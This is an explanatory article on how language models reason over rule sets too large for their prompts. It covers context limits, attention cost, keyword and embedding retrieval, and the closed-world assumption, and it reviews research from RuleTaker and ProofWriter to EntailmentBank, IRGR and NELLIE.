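# Reasoning over rule sets too large for a language model's prompt

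## Facts, rules, prompt limits and retrieval

Rule-based reasoning means drawing conclusions from facts about particular things and general rules about what follows from what. Tax codes, baggage policies, clinical guidelines and libraries of mathematical theorems consist largely of such rules. For most of the history of artificial intelligence, people had to translate rules into a formal language before a computer could reason over them, and the translation was slow and difficult. A large language model, the kind of program behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, can take the rules in ordinary English. The user puts facts, rules and a question into the prompt, the text the model reads before it answers.

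This works well for a page of rules. With fifty thousand rules, or five million, there are two broad options. Full prompting puts the whole rule set into the prompt and leaves the model to find the relevant rules. Retrieval first runs an automatic search, then gives the model only the small part of the rule set that the search returns. Each can fail, as a four-line example shows.

### The birds example

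A fact is a statement given as true of a particular thing. A rule is a general statement that if certain conditions hold, a conclusion follows. The rule set is all the facts and rules that a question may draw on, whether or not they are in the prompt. Here is a very small one:

- Rule 1: If someone is a bird and is not abnormal, they can fly.
- Rule 2: Every ostrich is a bird.
- Rule 3: Every ostrich is abnormal.
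- Fact: Bill is an ostrich.

Bill cannot fly under these rules. He is a bird by rule 2 and abnormal by rule 3. Under rule 1, a bird can fly only if it is not abnormal, so the rule does not apply to him, and no other rule would allow him to fly. Using the conclusion of one rule to meet the conditions of another is called chaining, and each step is a hop. Bill's case takes two hops, the first from "ostrich" to "bird" and "abnormal", and the second from there to whether he can fly.

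The puzzle goes back to the computer scientist John McCarthy. In *Transformers as Soft Reasoners over Language*, Clark, Tafjord and Richardson (2020) tested a language model on a longer version. That version includes a rule, omitted from the four lines above, that ostriches cannot fly, which would settle Bill's case in a single step.

Rule 3 is a needed rule for this question because the correct answer depends on it. A distractor rule is one that is present but does not affect the answer. "A wounded bird is abnormal" would be a related distractor, because it shares terms with the needed rule and may seem relevant. A rule about when an electrical circuit is complete would be an unrelated distractor. In a rule set of realistic size, nearly every rule is a distractor for any one question.

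### Three limits on full prompting

A rule set can be too long for the prompt, it can fit but cost too much to process, or it can fit at an acceptable cost but the model can still use it badly. A remedy for one of these problems may not help with the others, although people often call them all "the context problem".

The first limit is the context window, the largest number of tokens a model can take in at once. Tokens are the units in which a model reads text. Google's *Understand and count tokens* puts 100 tokens at about 60 to 80 English words, so Rule 1 above, which has twelve words, takes 15 to 20 tokens. Twenty tokens per rule is a convenient round figure, though a clause from a real policy can take several times that many.

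| Size | Tokens | Rules at 20 tokens each |
|---|---|---|
| The 2020 model of Clark and colleagues | 512 | about 25 |
| A million-token window | 1,000,000 | about 50,000 |
| A rule set of five million rules | 100,000,000 | 5,000,000 |

The leading models of late 2026 are all near the middle row. Claude Fable 5.2 has a window of one million tokens, according to the line-up table in Anthropic's Chinese-language model page *Claude Fable 5.1 与 Claude Mythos 5.1*. Google's Gemini 4 Neon has the same, according to Free Press Journal's *Google Launches Gemini 4 Neon Mid-Tier AI Model* (2026). OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra has a window of 1,050,000 tokens, of which only 922,000 can be input, according to TrustList's directory listing *GPT-6.2 Astra*. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* gives the same limits for the preceding model.

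The model's output has to fit in the context window too, which slightly reduces the room for rules. Anthropic counts the model's hidden "thinking" as part of that output. Claude Fable 5.2 can write up to 128,000 tokens in one response. Reserving space for all of them leaves about 872,000 tokens for the rules, or about 43,600 rules. The figure for GPT-6.2 Astra is about 46,100 rules.

The context window has grown roughly two-thousandfold since 2020, but a set of five million rules is still a hundred times too big for it. Splitting the set across a hundred prompts does little to help, because two rules that must be chained together may land in different prompts, and then no single prompt contains every rule the proof needs.

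The second limit is the computation needed to process a long prompt. Current language models are transformers, whose core operation is attention. For each token, the model computes a "query" and a "key", both lists of numbers. It multiplies the token's query with the key of every earlier token, and the result determines how much each earlier token contributes to the model's representation of the later one. A prompt of *n* tokens contains about *n*²/2 such pairs, so doubling the prompt's length roughly quadruples the number of pairs.

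A prompt with 25 rules, or 500 tokens, has about 125,000 pairs of tokens for attention to compare, while one with 50,000 rules, or a million tokens, has about 500 billion. The rule set is 2,000 times larger, but the attention work is four million times larger, and the model repeats that work across its layers. The rest of a transformer's work grows only in proportion to length, which is why the quadratic growth of attention is hard to notice in a short prompt.

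Designers can reduce this computation. *Primers • Gemma 4*, a guide to one of Google's open models, describes a model in which some layers let each token attend only to the nearest *w* tokens, so the computation in those layers is proportional to *n* times *w*. If *w* were 1,000, a million-token prompt would need about a billion pairs in such a layer, instead of 500 billion. But in that layer, a rule's tokens cannot attend to those of a rule it chains with thirty thousand rules earlier. Gemma 4 keeps full attention in its other layers, including the last, so the square term is smaller but still present.

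Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2* lists $8 per million input tokens, so a full window costs about $8 per question before any output. If every prompt starts with the same rule set, the provider can store the processed text and reuse it. Anthropic charges $0.20 per million tokens for reading this cache, a fortieth of the normal price, which makes full prompting realistic when there are many questions about a stable rule set. Caching helps much less when the rules change often, because the provider can reuse the stored text only up to the first change. According to TrustList, OpenAI doubles the input price on the whole request when a prompt to GPT-6.2 Astra exceeds 272,000 input tokens, about 13,600 rules, so filling the input limit costs nearly $15. Twenty retrieved rules, by comparison, take 400 tokens and cost about a third of a cent at Anthropic's price.

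The third limit is that a model can fail to use the rule it needs, or apply a distractor instead, even when the prompt contains every rule. Larger context windows and lower prices do not solve this problem. The cleanest way to measure how much it affects a model is to keep the question and its needed rules fixed while adding distractors.

Retrieval is attractive because it can shorten the prompt, and a short prompt fits in the context window, costs little and contains few distractors. Google's *Long context* attributes the rapid adoption of retrieval to context windows that were too small. Rule sets under about 40,000 rules now fit, so the remaining reasons to use retrieval for them are lower cost and fewer distractors.

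### Keyword search, embeddings and hybrids

The older way to search is by shared words. The standard formula is BM25, which gives each text in the collection a score for a query:

score = Σ idf(t) · f · (k₁ + 1) / (f + k₁ · (1 − b + b · L/A))

The sum runs over the words *t* of the query. Here *f* is the number of times *t* occurs in the text, *L* is the length of the text, and *A* is the average length of all texts. The constants k₁ and b are commonly about 1.2 and 0.75. The factor idf(t) gives rare words more weight and equals ln(1 + (N − n + 0.5)/(n + 0.5)), where *N* is the number of texts and *n* is the number that contain *t*. Among a million rules, a word that occurs in ten of them has a weight of about 11.5, and a word that occurs in half of them has a weight of about 0.7.

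Most of this formula matters little when the texts are rules. Rules are short and similar in length, and they seldom repeat a word, so *f* is nearly always 0 or 1. A rule's score is therefore roughly the sum of the rarity values of the words it shares with the question, and it is exactly zero if they share none.

Dense retrieval is meant to find relevant rules even when they don't share exact words with the question. A neural network called an embedding model turns each text into a vector of several hundred or a few thousand numbers. It is trained to give texts with related meanings vectors that point in similar directions. The search embeds every rule once in advance, embeds the question when it arrives, and ranks the rules by the cosine of the angle between each rule's vector and the question's. A question about "flightless birds" can therefore find a rule about ostriches. However, the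 score is not very sensitive to details that matter a great deal in a rule, such as a "not" or which of two similar names a fact is about. Keyword search is better with names and rare terms.

Since the two make different mistakes, many systems run both and merge the rankings. Their scores have no common scale (a cosine cannot exceed 1, while BM25 has no fixed ceiling), so the usual method, reciprocal rank fusion, ignores scores and uses only positions:

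RRF(d) = Σ 1 / (c + rankᵢ(d))

Here rankᵢ(d) is the position of rule *d* in the *i*-th ranking and *c* is a constant, usually 60. With *c* = 60, a rule that comes first in the keyword search and fortieth in the dense search scores 1/61 + 1/100, or about 0.026. A rule that comes fifth in both scores higher, at 2/65, or about 0.031. The method favours rules on which the two searches roughly agree, but it can do little for a rule that both rank low.

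The usual measure is recall at *k*, the share of needed rules among the first *k* rules a search returns. If a question needs four rules and three of them are in the top ten, recall at 10 is 0.75. Raising *k* never lowers recall, and a large window has room for many rules. A thousand rules take 20,000 tokens, 2% of a million-token window. But most of the extra rules are related distractors, because the search picks rules that resemble the question. A large *k* therefore makes missed rules less likely but brings back some of the third limit.

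### Why reasoning makes retrieval harder

Search engines were developed for questions whose answer is in a passage that resembles the question, but a chain of rules that answers a question need not resemble it.

If we add the rule "Nobody who is wounded can fly" to Bill's example, a keyword search for "Can Bill fly?" gives three texts a positive score. The fact about Bill shares his name, while rule 1 and the new rule, which is a distractor, share "can" and "fly". Rule 3, "Every ostrich is abnormal", shares no words with the question and scores zero, so a search that returns the top three texts leaves out the rule that decides the answer. An embedding search may do somewhat better, since ostriches and flight are related topics, but the question points to ostriches no more than to penguins or kites. The word that leads to rule 3, "ostrich", is in the fact about Bill.

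Yu, Cao and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Factual Knowledge*, built RuleWorld, a test with 4.94 million shared rules, so that the rules a question needs are hard to find from its wording. One rule says that if X is happy, X will go to the forest. Another says that entering a forest sets an entity on fire. If a question asks what happens to Tom, who is happy, the first rule shares the word "happy" with it. The second rule shares no such word, and its link to the question, "forest", appears only in the first rule's conclusion. General knowledge doesn't help, because the rules deliberately defy common sense and no embedding model has learned to associate happiness with fire. The rules also refer to X, never to Tom. Yu and colleagues argue that because the rules are this abstract, they match the wording of questions poorly, and that this is a main reason why both finding and applying rules become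 brittle at scale.

One response is to search more than once. The first search finds that Bill is an ostrich, and a second search for "ostrich" finds rules 2 and 3. A system can also work backwards from the question. Rule 1 mentions "abnormal", so the system can search for what makes someone abnormal. Both methods work here, but they add a search for each hop, and each search depends on the step before it. If a system misses the rule about happiness and the forest, nothing leads it to search for "forest".

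Even without this dependence, small error rates compound. Suppose a search finds each needed rule with probability 0.9 and the misses are independent. It finds all of four needed rules with probability 0.9⁴, or 66%, and all of eight with 0.9⁸, or 43%. These sizes are realistic, since RuleWorld's hardest questions need up to eight rules, or chains of up to four hops. To find all eight rules with probability 0.9, the search would need to find each one with a probability of about 98.7%.

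Independence is a simplification, and it matters which way reality departs from it. Take an average recall of 0.9 on questions that need eight rules each. If the misses cluster, so that the search finds everything for most questions and nothing at all for a few, then 90% of questions have their full set. If they spread out as thinly as possible, one missing rule per affected question, only 20% do. The same average is compatible with both. Recall at *k* is a useful number for comparing two search methods, but for questions that need several rules the more telling figure is the share of questions for which the search found every one of them. (An incomplete set does not always mean a wrong answer, of course. A model can guess, and a yes-or-no question forgives half of all guesses.)

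### What a missing rule does in a closed world

The harm from a missed rule depends on how the model treats statements it cannot prove. Rule 1 applies only to birds that are not abnormal, but the rule set contains no statement that any particular bird is not abnormal. The closed-world assumption fills this gap by counting as false whatever does not follow from the facts and rules. Within a rule, this is called negation as failure. The condition "not abnormal" holds whenever the attempt to prove "abnormal" fails.

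Assuming that anything unprovable is false is very convenient for rules with exceptions. If Arthur is an ordinary bird, he can fly, because no rule makes him abnormal. Without the assumption, someone would have to state that each bird is normal before rule 1 could apply to it. Clark and colleagues use the assumption throughout but acknowledge that it can be counterintuitive. Given only the rule that a car without gas does not work, their model infers that the car is not working, because it cannot prove that the tank has gas.

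In the birds example, an imperfect search might return the fact about Bill, rule 1 and rule 2 but miss rule 3. Bill is an ostrich, so by rule 2 he is a bird. Nothing in the prompt makes him abnormal, so under the closed-world assumption he is not abnormal. Rule 1 therefore applies, and the model concludes that Bill can fly.

Every step of this reasoning follows correctly from the prompt. The error is entirely in the search, and the prompt contains no sign of it, because a rule that the search missed looks the same as a rule that does not exist. Logicians call this kind of reasoning non-monotonic because removing a statement can allow a new conclusion. When an exception is missing, the model therefore reaches a wrong answer with a valid-looking proof, rather than failing to reach an answer.

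Other gaps are harder to detect. If the search misses only rule 2, the model cannot prove that Bill is a bird, so rule 1 does not apply and the model answers no. That answer is correct, but only by luck, and the same happens if only rule 1 is missing. A test that scores only the final answer would give the search full marks in both cases. Lucky answers like these are easy to get under the closed-world assumption, because anything the model fails to prove counts as false.

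One could tell the model that it has only a selection of the rules and allow it to answer "unknown". It would then rightly give that answer about Bill. Strictly speaking, it would also have to answer "unknown" about Arthur, however good the search, because the only evidence that he is normal is that the search found no rule to the contrary. Redundancy among the rules also offers some protection. In the longer puzzle of Clark and colleagues, a search that missed rule 3 might still return the rule that ostriches cannot fly. The prompt would then support both answers about Bill, and the contradiction would be a sign that a rule was missing.

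## RuleTaker, 2020: reasoning within 512 tokens

By 2020 neural networks could apply a single rule stated in English, but nobody had shown that a transformer could chain several. Systems that chained rules usually needed them translated into formal logic first. Clark and colleagues at the Allen Institute for AI skipped the translation. They trained a transformer on tens of thousands of small reasoning problems in English, then tested it on rule sets it had never seen. They called the trained models RuleTakers, a reference to the Advice Taker, McCarthy's 1959 proposal for a program that would reason from knowledge people gave it.

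### Generating the problems

A program generated every training problem. It first drew a random rule set of 1 to 16 facts and 1 to 9 rules (at most 8, according to an appendix to the paper). Half of the sets are about people and their attributes, and the other half are about animals, their attributes, and which of them chase, like or eat one another. Each rule has one or two conditions and a conclusion.

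The program then derived everything that follows from the set by applying the rules to the facts, adding the conclusions to the facts, and repeating this until nothing new appeared. This exhaustive forward inference finds every provable statement along with its proofs, so nobody had to label the answers by hand. Each question is a statement to judge true or false, and its depth is the number of hops needed to settle it. At depth 0 the statement is already in the prompt. A rule set with questions up to depth 5 has up to 24 questions, half true and half false. Some of the false ones are statements with no proof, which count as false under the closed-world assumption. Templates then turned the logic into English.

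One of the paper's examples has ten facts and four rules. Two of the facts are that Bob is big and that he is round. Two of the rules are that big people are rough and that all rough people are green, so "Bob is green" is true, at depth 2. Under another rule, anyone who is round and big is blue. That rule is a related distractor because it also applies to Bob but doesn't affect whether he is green.

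Clark and colleagues made five collections of 100,000 questions each, with maximum depths of 0, 1, 2, 3 and 5, and kept the rule sets for training and testing separate. The model was RoBERTa-large, a transformer with about 355 million parameters. It took the whole rule set and the question together as input and produced a single number, without writing out any reasoning. A number above zero counted as "true".

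The model that trained on questions up to depth 5 answered 99.2% of the test questions correctly, where guessing would get 50%. The more surprising result came from models that trained on shallower questions and then faced chains of five hops:

| Deepest questions in training | Accuracy at depth 5 |
|---|---|
| 0 hops | 11.2% |
| 1 hop | 12.3% |
| 2 hops | 37.2% |
| 3 hops | 97.6% |
| 5 hops | 99.8% |

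The top row is far below chance because the model had learned to label a statement false unless it appeared in the prompt, and the correct answer to most questions at that depth is true. Models began to generalize to chains longer than those in training when the training depth increased from two hops to three.

They also followed rules in the prompt that contradicted common knowledge. In an example Clark, Tafjord and Richardson give on the dataset's page, RuleTaker concludes that iron nails conduct electricity if the rules make iron a metal, and that they do not if the rules make iron an insulator.

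The models made more errors when the wording or subject of the rules changed. When crowdworkers rephrased the rules in freer English, the best of the original models scored 66.6%, though a model that also trained on rephrased rules scored 98.8%. On a handwritten set of twelve rules about electrical circuits, the model trained only to depth 1 scored 97.5%, but the model trained to the greatest depth scored 76.7%. Clark and colleagues traced most of these errors to a type of question that was very rare in the training data.

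### The sentence-removal test

A high score does not tell us which sentences the answers depended on. To find out, Clark and colleagues took the 5,904 provable questions in the test set whose rule sets had no negation, and deleted the sentences of each rule set one at a time. This made 113,978 altered problems, about 19 for each question. They called a sentence critical if every proof of the statement uses it. Deleting a critical sentence should change the answer from true to false, and deleting any other sentence should leave it at true. (They excluded negation because there a deletion can also make new statements true, as the missing exception did for Bill the ostrich.)

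The deleted sentence was irrelevant in 93,232 of the altered problems, and the model's answer stayed the same over 99% of the time. In the other 20,746, the sentence was critical, and the model's answer flipped only 81% of the time.

The first figure is weak evidence by itself, since a model that answered "true" to everything would score 100% on it. That model would score zero on the second, so the 81% shows that RuleTaker was using the needed sentences. On average, about 3.5 of the 19 sentences were critical. The rest were mostly related distractors, because a rule set with at most four characters and a handful of attributes keeps reusing the same words, so RuleTaker could not have found the critical sentences by topic alone. Within 19 sentences, it could tell relevant from irrelevant fairly well, but in about a fifth of the cases it still accepted a conclusion after its proof had lost a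 necessary step.

That last failure matters for retrieval because a search that misses a needed rule also removes a critical sentence. If RuleTaker behaved the same way on the results of such a search, it would usually answer "false", which is wrong for the full rule set. About a fifth of the time it would still give the right answer by luck, and the missed rule would go unnoticed.

The deletions can also be used to select sentences, by keeping those whose removal flips the answer. On average per question, 98.7% of the selected sentences were critical, and they made up 86.9% of all the critical ones. But the method runs the model once per sentence and needs the whole rule set in the prompt. The test also removed distractors without ever adding any, so it shows how the model performs with about 16 of them but not with 160.

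### Shortcuts and harder problems

Two later papers give reasons to doubt that models trained this way had learned a general method of reasoning. In *On the Paradox of Learning to Reason from Data*, Zhang, Li and colleagues (2022) trained BERT, a close relative of RoBERTa, on a similar but simpler kind of problem. They generated problems in two ways, either drawing the rules at random and then computing the answers, or assigning the answers first and then drawing rules that agree with them. Both methods can produce every problem of this kind. A BERT model trained on problems from the first method scored 95.5% on new ones at depth 6, but only 57.3% on problems from the second. The network was large enough for the task, since Zhang and colleagues also set its weights by hand so that it solved every problem correctly, but training did not produce such weights.

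Part of the explanation is that the model used the number of rules as a clue. Without negation, adding a rule can create proofs but never remove them, so statements are more likely to be provable in larger rule sets. Among the randomly drawn problems with 80 rules, 92.7% had the answer "true". This clue should be weak in RuleTaker's own data, where each rule set comes with about as many true questions as false ones, but Zhang and colleagues argue that there are countless such clues and that removing them all is infeasible. In any experiment that enlarges rule sets, a model's accuracy can change for reasons unrelated to reasoning unless the added rules leave the balance of answers unchanged.

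Richardson, who co-wrote the RuleTaker paper, and Sabharwal made the problems harder while keeping them about the same size in *Pushing the Limits of Rule Reasoning in Transformers through Natural Language Satisfiability* (2021). They found that a standard logic solver could solve at least half of the original problems without trial and error. They then built harder rule sets in the same style, choosing combinations of rules that are about as likely to be consistent as contradictory, which makes the answer hard to guess from surface patterns. Two models that scored 97.5% and 98.7% on the standard test scored 57.7% and 59.6% on the harder problems, where always giving the more common answer would score 50%. Short prompts can therefore be hard for a model, so a failure on a long prompt is not necessarily due to its length.

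### The limit of 512 tokens

Clark and colleagues acknowledge that their rule sets were small, with fewer than 20 facts and 10 rules. They note that larger sets run into the model's 512-token limit, and that handling them might require a different transformer design or a way to fetch the relevant rules from a larger store of knowledge. The first approach led to the million-token windows of 2026, and the second is retrieval.

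In RuleTaker, each question came with its own rule set, all of it in the prompt, so the model didn't have to search for rules. At roughly ten tokens per sentence, the average set took up less than half of the 512-token window. The results therefore cover only reasoning with all the needed rules already in the prompt, among a modest number of distractors. No experiment used a rule set too large for the prompt. This was normal for the field and remained so for years. Yu and colleagues compared RuleWorld with eight earlier tests of rule-based reasoning, and only one of them, RuleArena, requires a model to find its rules in a large shared pool.

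### ProofWriter: one step at a time

*ProofWriter* (Tafjord, Dalvi Mishra and Clark, 2020) followed RuleTaker within the year and came from the same institute. It used an 11-billion-parameter version of T5, a transformer that generates text. It also fixed some faults in how RuleTaker's data handled negation, and added a version of the data in which "unknown" is a possible answer.

They compared two ways of producing proofs. In the all-at-once method, the model writes the answer and the full proof together. In the iterative method, it writes a single conclusion that follows from one rule, a program adds that conclusion to the rule set as a new sentence, and the model runs again on the longer set. In one example, the 27-sentence set includes the fact that the cow likes the bald eagle and the rule that anything that likes the bald eagle is rough. The model outputs "The cow is rough", which becomes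 sentence 28. When the model has nothing more to add, the program looks for the question among the conclusions.

Both methods did well on proof depths included in their training. When trained only to depth 3, however, the all-at-once method got 27.4% of depth-5 proofs exactly right, while the iterative method got 87.8%. The iterative method splits a five-hop proof into five easy problems and rarely fails at any of them.

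The iterative method makes the size problem worse, though. It derives every conclusion it can, whether or not it is needed to answer the question. In the deepest collection, this adds about ten sentences per rule set, and sometimes as many as 21. A rule set that fits in the prompt at the start may no longer fit by the end, and in a few cases the prompt did reach the 512-token limit. Tafjord and colleagues repeat the earlier proposal that larger sets might need "a retrieval mechanism" to manage the facts and rules the model works with. Retrieval would suit their method, since each new conclusion could trigger a new search, but the first tests with a whole corpus came only in 2021, with EntailmentBank.

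They also trained a model to list missing facts. Given a statement that the rule set does not support, it lists each fact that would, on its own, complete a proof. In one example, it lists "Dave is young" and "Dave is smart" for the statement "Dave is rough". The list was exactly right for 93.5% of questions drawn from the deepest collection. Such a list seems like a natural search query, but the paper doesn't use it as one, and it covers only missing facts, so it would not reveal a missing rule.

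ProofWriter still read every sentence at every step, and distractors could mislead it. In *FaiRR*, Sanyal, Singh and Ren (2022) took problems that ProofWriter had got wrong and cut them down to the needed sentences. One prompt then contained only the rule that blue people are quiet and the fact that Chris is blue, and ProofWriter correctly concluded that Chris is quiet. When they put back "Steve is blue", it concluded that Dave is quiet, although the prompt didn't mention Dave. Because they picked these cases from known errors, the examples show that a single distractor can mislead ProofWriter, but not how often this happens.

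FaiRR, their own system, separates selection from reasoning. One model picks a rule, a second picks the facts that go with it, and a third receives only those sentences and writes the conclusion. FaiRR ran 3.5 times faster than iterative ProofWriter. When the test used unfamiliar names, it answered 96.8% of questions correctly, compared with 89.6% for ProofWriter. Most of its errors came from stopping before it had picked every rule the proof needed. The model that picks the rule still has to take every rule as input, so FaiRR keeps irrelevant sentences out of the reasoning step but doesn't allow a larger rule set.

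### The same test with longer prompts

Current models accept far longer prompts. Al-Negheimish, Ilieva and Kim (2026), in *Probing for Long-Horizon Deductive Reasoning Capabilities in Language Models with Prolog*, extended this kind of test to depth 22 and prompts of about 62,000 tokens, with rules written in the programming language Prolog instead of English. They tested eight models, all of which write out their reasoning before they answer, and all the prompts fitted easily in the models' context windows. The best model, GPT-5.5, fell to 67% accuracy at depth 20, and most of the others were near 50%, the accuracy of guessing, at depths beyond 10. The models mostly failed by declaring provable statements unprovable.

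In the main experiment every rule was needed, so longer prompts always meant longer proofs. To separate the effects of prompt length and proof length, Al-Negheimish and colleagues also asked shallow questions about rule sets built for depth 10, where most of the rules were distractors. On questions that required only looking up a fact, four open models averaged 99.1% accuracy with prompts of about 133 tokens and 85.5% with prompts of about 2,600, which is only about five times RuleTaker's limit. Some of that drop may be due to missing answers, because two of the four models often ran out of room for their reasoning on the longer prompts.

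## EntailmentBank, 2021: the same proofs from given sentences and from a whole corpus

RuleTaker and its first successors always had every needed sentence in the prompt. In *Explaining Answers with Entailment Trees*, Dalvi, Jansen and colleagues (2021) used their dataset, EntailmentBank, to test a model on the same 340 proofs under three conditions. The model got only the needed sentences, the needed sentences mixed with distractors, or the sentences a search found in a corpus of thousands of science sentences. In the third condition, the search could miss sentences the proof needed.

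### Entailment trees

An entailment tree is a proof in ordinary sentences. Its root is the hypothesis, which is a question and its correct answer rewritten as one statement. Its leaves are sentences from the supplied text. The intermediate conclusions between them are new sentences that the model has to write. A tree is valid if each conclusion follows from the sentences directly below it. This standard is looser than RuleTaker's, since a conclusion counts if a person would typically infer it.

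In one of the paper's examples, the hypothesis is that eruptions can cause plants to die. The supplied sentences include that eruptions produce ash clouds, that ash blocks sunlight, and that plants die without sunlight. The first two give the intermediate conclusion "Eruptions block sunlight", which combines with the third to give the hypothesis, so the proof takes two hops. Another supplied sentence, that eruptions emit lava, is a distractor that the proof doesn't use, although lava does kill plants.

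The questions come from ARC, a collection of grade-school science questions, and most of the sentences come from WorldTree, a corpus written for such questions. Three trained students built 1,840 trees in about 600 hours. The average tree has 7.6 sentences and 3.2 steps. Half of the trees have one or two steps, and the largest have 17.

Dalvi and colleagues call the entries in the corpus facts, but most are general statements that work as rules. For example, a model can use "paper is recyclable" to conclude that a particular piece of paper is recyclable. In a sample of 100 steps, about a third applied an explicit rule about the subject, such as the rule that species with similar characteristics may share an ancestor. Many others applied a statement about a kind of thing to one example, such as applying a statement about reflective objects to a mirror.

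### The three conditions

In the first condition, the prompt contains the hypothesis and the sentences needed to prove it, 4.5 on average. In the second, it also contains distractors. Dalvi and colleagues mention 15 to 20 distractors in one place and a total of 30 sentences in another. Cheng, Zhuang and colleagues (2025), in *InteGround*, counted 25 sentences for every question in the published test set, so about 20 per question are distractors.

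In the third condition, the model starts with only the hypothesis and the corpus. The corpus has around 11,000 sentences, according to Ribeiro, Wang and colleagues (2022) in *Entailment Tree Explanations via Iterative Retrieval-Generation Reasoner*. At 20 tokens each, that is 220,000 tokens, or 22% of a million-token window. Dalvi and colleagues used a model that took only 512 tokens, or about 25 sentences. They therefore used a trained ranking model to score every sentence in the corpus against the question and answer, and put the 25 highest-scoring sentences into the prompt.

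The tree-writing model, EntailmentWriter, was the 11-billion-parameter T5 that ProofWriter had used, now trained on 1,313 of the trees. It wrote each tree all at once, and a program then compared it with the students' tree. A step counted as correct only if it combined exactly the same sentences as the students' step. A whole tree counted as correct only if the leaves, the steps and the meaning of the intermediate conclusions all matched.

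| Condition | Sentences available | Leaf F1 | Every leaf right | Every step right | Whole tree right |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Needed sentences only | 4.5 on average | 99.0 | 89.4% | 38.2% | 35.3% |
| With distractors | 25 | 89.1 | 48.8% | 27.7% | 25.6% |
| Whole corpus | about 11,000, of which the model reads 25 | 39.9 | 3.8% | 2.9% | 2.9% |

Leaf F1 gives partial credit by combining the share of the model's leaves that belong in the reference tree with the share of the reference tree's leaves that the model used.

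The scoring program marks a model's steps wrong if they group the right leaves differently from the reference tree, even when the proof is valid. Dalvi and colleagues judged 50 trees from the first condition by hand and accepted 58%, whereas the program accepted only about 36% in that condition. The scores are therefore more useful for comparing conditions than for measuring how often the model reasoned correctly.

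The proofs the model got entirely right were mostly very short. With distractors, it got 87 whole trees right, and 69 of those had a single step. It got none of the 79 trees with five or more steps right.

### The cost of distractors and the cost of the search

Out of 340 trees, the model got 120 right when given only the needed sentences, 87 when distractors were added, and 10 when the sentences came from a search of the whole corpus.

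The first loss is fairly small, given that about four in five sentences in the prompt had become irrelevant. The model's score for choosing leaves fell much more than its whole-tree score, probably because it chose badly mainly on large trees, which it seldom got right anyway. With distractors, it chose exactly the right leaves for 87% of the one-step trees but for only 6% of those with six or more steps.

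The second loss came mainly from the search, which found only 66.1% of the needed sentences on average. Prompt length had little to do with it, because Dalvi and colleagues used the same trained model in both conditions and gave it about 25 sentences each time. The search could not have found some of the missing sentences, because certain trees need a detail from the question itself, such as that a ball rolls down a hill, which the corpus doesn't contain.

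But missing sentences do not seem to explain the whole drop. Ribeiro and colleagues tested the same search method and found that it returned every needed sentence for 34.7% of questions. If the model had done as well on those questions as it did with distractors, it would have got about 9% of all trees right (34.7% of 25.6%). That estimate is probably low, because a complete set is easier to find for small trees, which are also easier to write. The model got 2.9%, so missing sentences account for at most 17 of the roughly 23 percentage points lost.

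The cause of the rest is less clear. The wrong sentences the search returns resemble the hypothesis, so they may be more misleading than the distractors in the second condition. Some of the trees may also have been valid proofs built from other sentences, although Dalvi and colleagues tried to prevent this by removing from the corpus any close matches to the needed sentences.

EntailmentBank concluded that the search mattered as much as the model that wrote the trees, and that progress would require either better retrieval or a model that could take in the whole corpus. It also suggested that a model could write a supporting sentence itself and then look for a match in the corpus. Researchers followed up on better retrieval and on writing sentences to match in 2022, but taking in the whole corpus had to wait for larger context windows.

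### IRGR: search, deduce, search again

One tree in the dataset explains why an astronaut needs the oxygen in a spacesuit backpack to breathe. One of its leaves, three levels below the hypothesis, is "a human is a kind of animal". A search for astronauts and oxygen is unlikely to return that sentence. Ribeiro and colleagues found the same pattern across the development set, the questions set aside for tuning the system. The needed sentences that their search found shared 28.5% more words with the hypothesis than those it missed, and were closer to the root, at an average depth of 2.3 instead of 3.0.

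Their system, IRGR, short for Iterative Retrieval-Generation Reasoner, alternates between searching and deducing. Unlike ProofWriter, which had all the sentences in its prompt, IRGR runs a new search before each conclusion. Suppose the hypothesis is "notebook paper can be recycled many times":

1. An embedding search with the hypothesis as its query returns up to 25 sentences. Among them are "paper is recyclable", "notebook paper is a kind of paper", and a definition of "recyclable" as able to be recycled many times.
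2. A T5 model reads the hypothesis and these sentences and writes a single step. It combines the first two sentences to conclude "notebook paper is recyclable".
3. The system removes those two sentences from the prompt and adds the new step. It then searches again, this time with both the hypothesis and the new step as the query.
4. T5 combines its earlier conclusion with the definition and reaches the hypothesis, which ends the loop.

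(Ribeiro and colleagues give this example with the three sentences already supplied. In the test, the system had to find them.)

Because the loop builds the tree from the leaves up, its first step often needs the sentences that least resemble the hypothesis, and it has no conclusions yet to search with. Ribeiro and colleagues therefore changed the first search. It picks 15 sentences using the hypothesis alone, then picks the others using the hypothesis together with sentences it has already retrieved. For example, a retrieved sentence about humans can lead to the sentence that humans are animals.

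They measured the effect of each change:

| System | Every needed sentence found | Whole tree right |
|---|---|---|
| EntailmentWriter | 34.7% | 2.9% |
| IRGR with one search, using the hypothesis alone | 40.3% | 3.2% |
| IRGR with one search, using earlier results too | 44.7% | 8.2% |
| IRGR with a new search before each step | 51.5% | 11.5% |

The 51.5% is an upper bound because the queries in that measurement used the students' intermediate conclusions instead of the model's own. The repeated searches could also return more than 25 sentences in total.

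The improvement came from retrieving better sentences, and IRGR was no better at writing proofs. When Ribeiro and colleagues supplied the needed sentences, IRGR got 32.1% of trees right and an EntailmentWriter of the same size got 33.5%. When they added distractors, the scores were 21.8% and 20.9%. Changing the first search contributed 5.0 points of the improvement, and alternating search and deduction contributed 3.3 points.

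Alternating also lets a wrong conclusion become part of the next query, which cannot happen with a single search. In a sample of trees with errors, 56% of the faulty steps had conclusions that did not follow from their premises. In the corpus condition, IRGR never got a whole tree with three or more steps right, so most of its successes were on proofs that needed little alternation. Researchers have since tried alternating retrieval on 10,000 of RuleWorld's rules, and newer agents direct their own searches.

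### NELLIE: searching backward from the answer

*NELLIE* (Weir, Clark and Van Durme, 2022) works in the opposite direction, starting with the hypothesis and looking for a sentence in the corpus that implies it. If it finds none, a language model proposes pairs of statements that would together imply the hypothesis, and the system tries to prove each statement in the same way. It can also retrieve one statement of the pair from the corpus, so the model writes only the other.

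For example, one hypothesis is that the frictional force between two sticks makes them hotter. NELLIE splits it into two statements, that friction raises an object's temperature and that friction is the force between two sticks moved against each other. It then splits the second statement into two more, that friction occurs when the surfaces of two objects move against each other and that sticks are objects. A search for "sticks are objects" finds "a stick is a kind of object" in the corpus. Working backward, the system writes an approximate version of the missing sentence before searching for it.

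Finding a proof is difficult because a statement can be proved in many ways and the corpus supports only a few of them. Each time NELLIE splits a statement, it generates about 100 pairs of sentences and uses other models to reject pairs that don't imply the statement. It spends up to three minutes on each possible answer. Its corpus has about 9,000 sentences.

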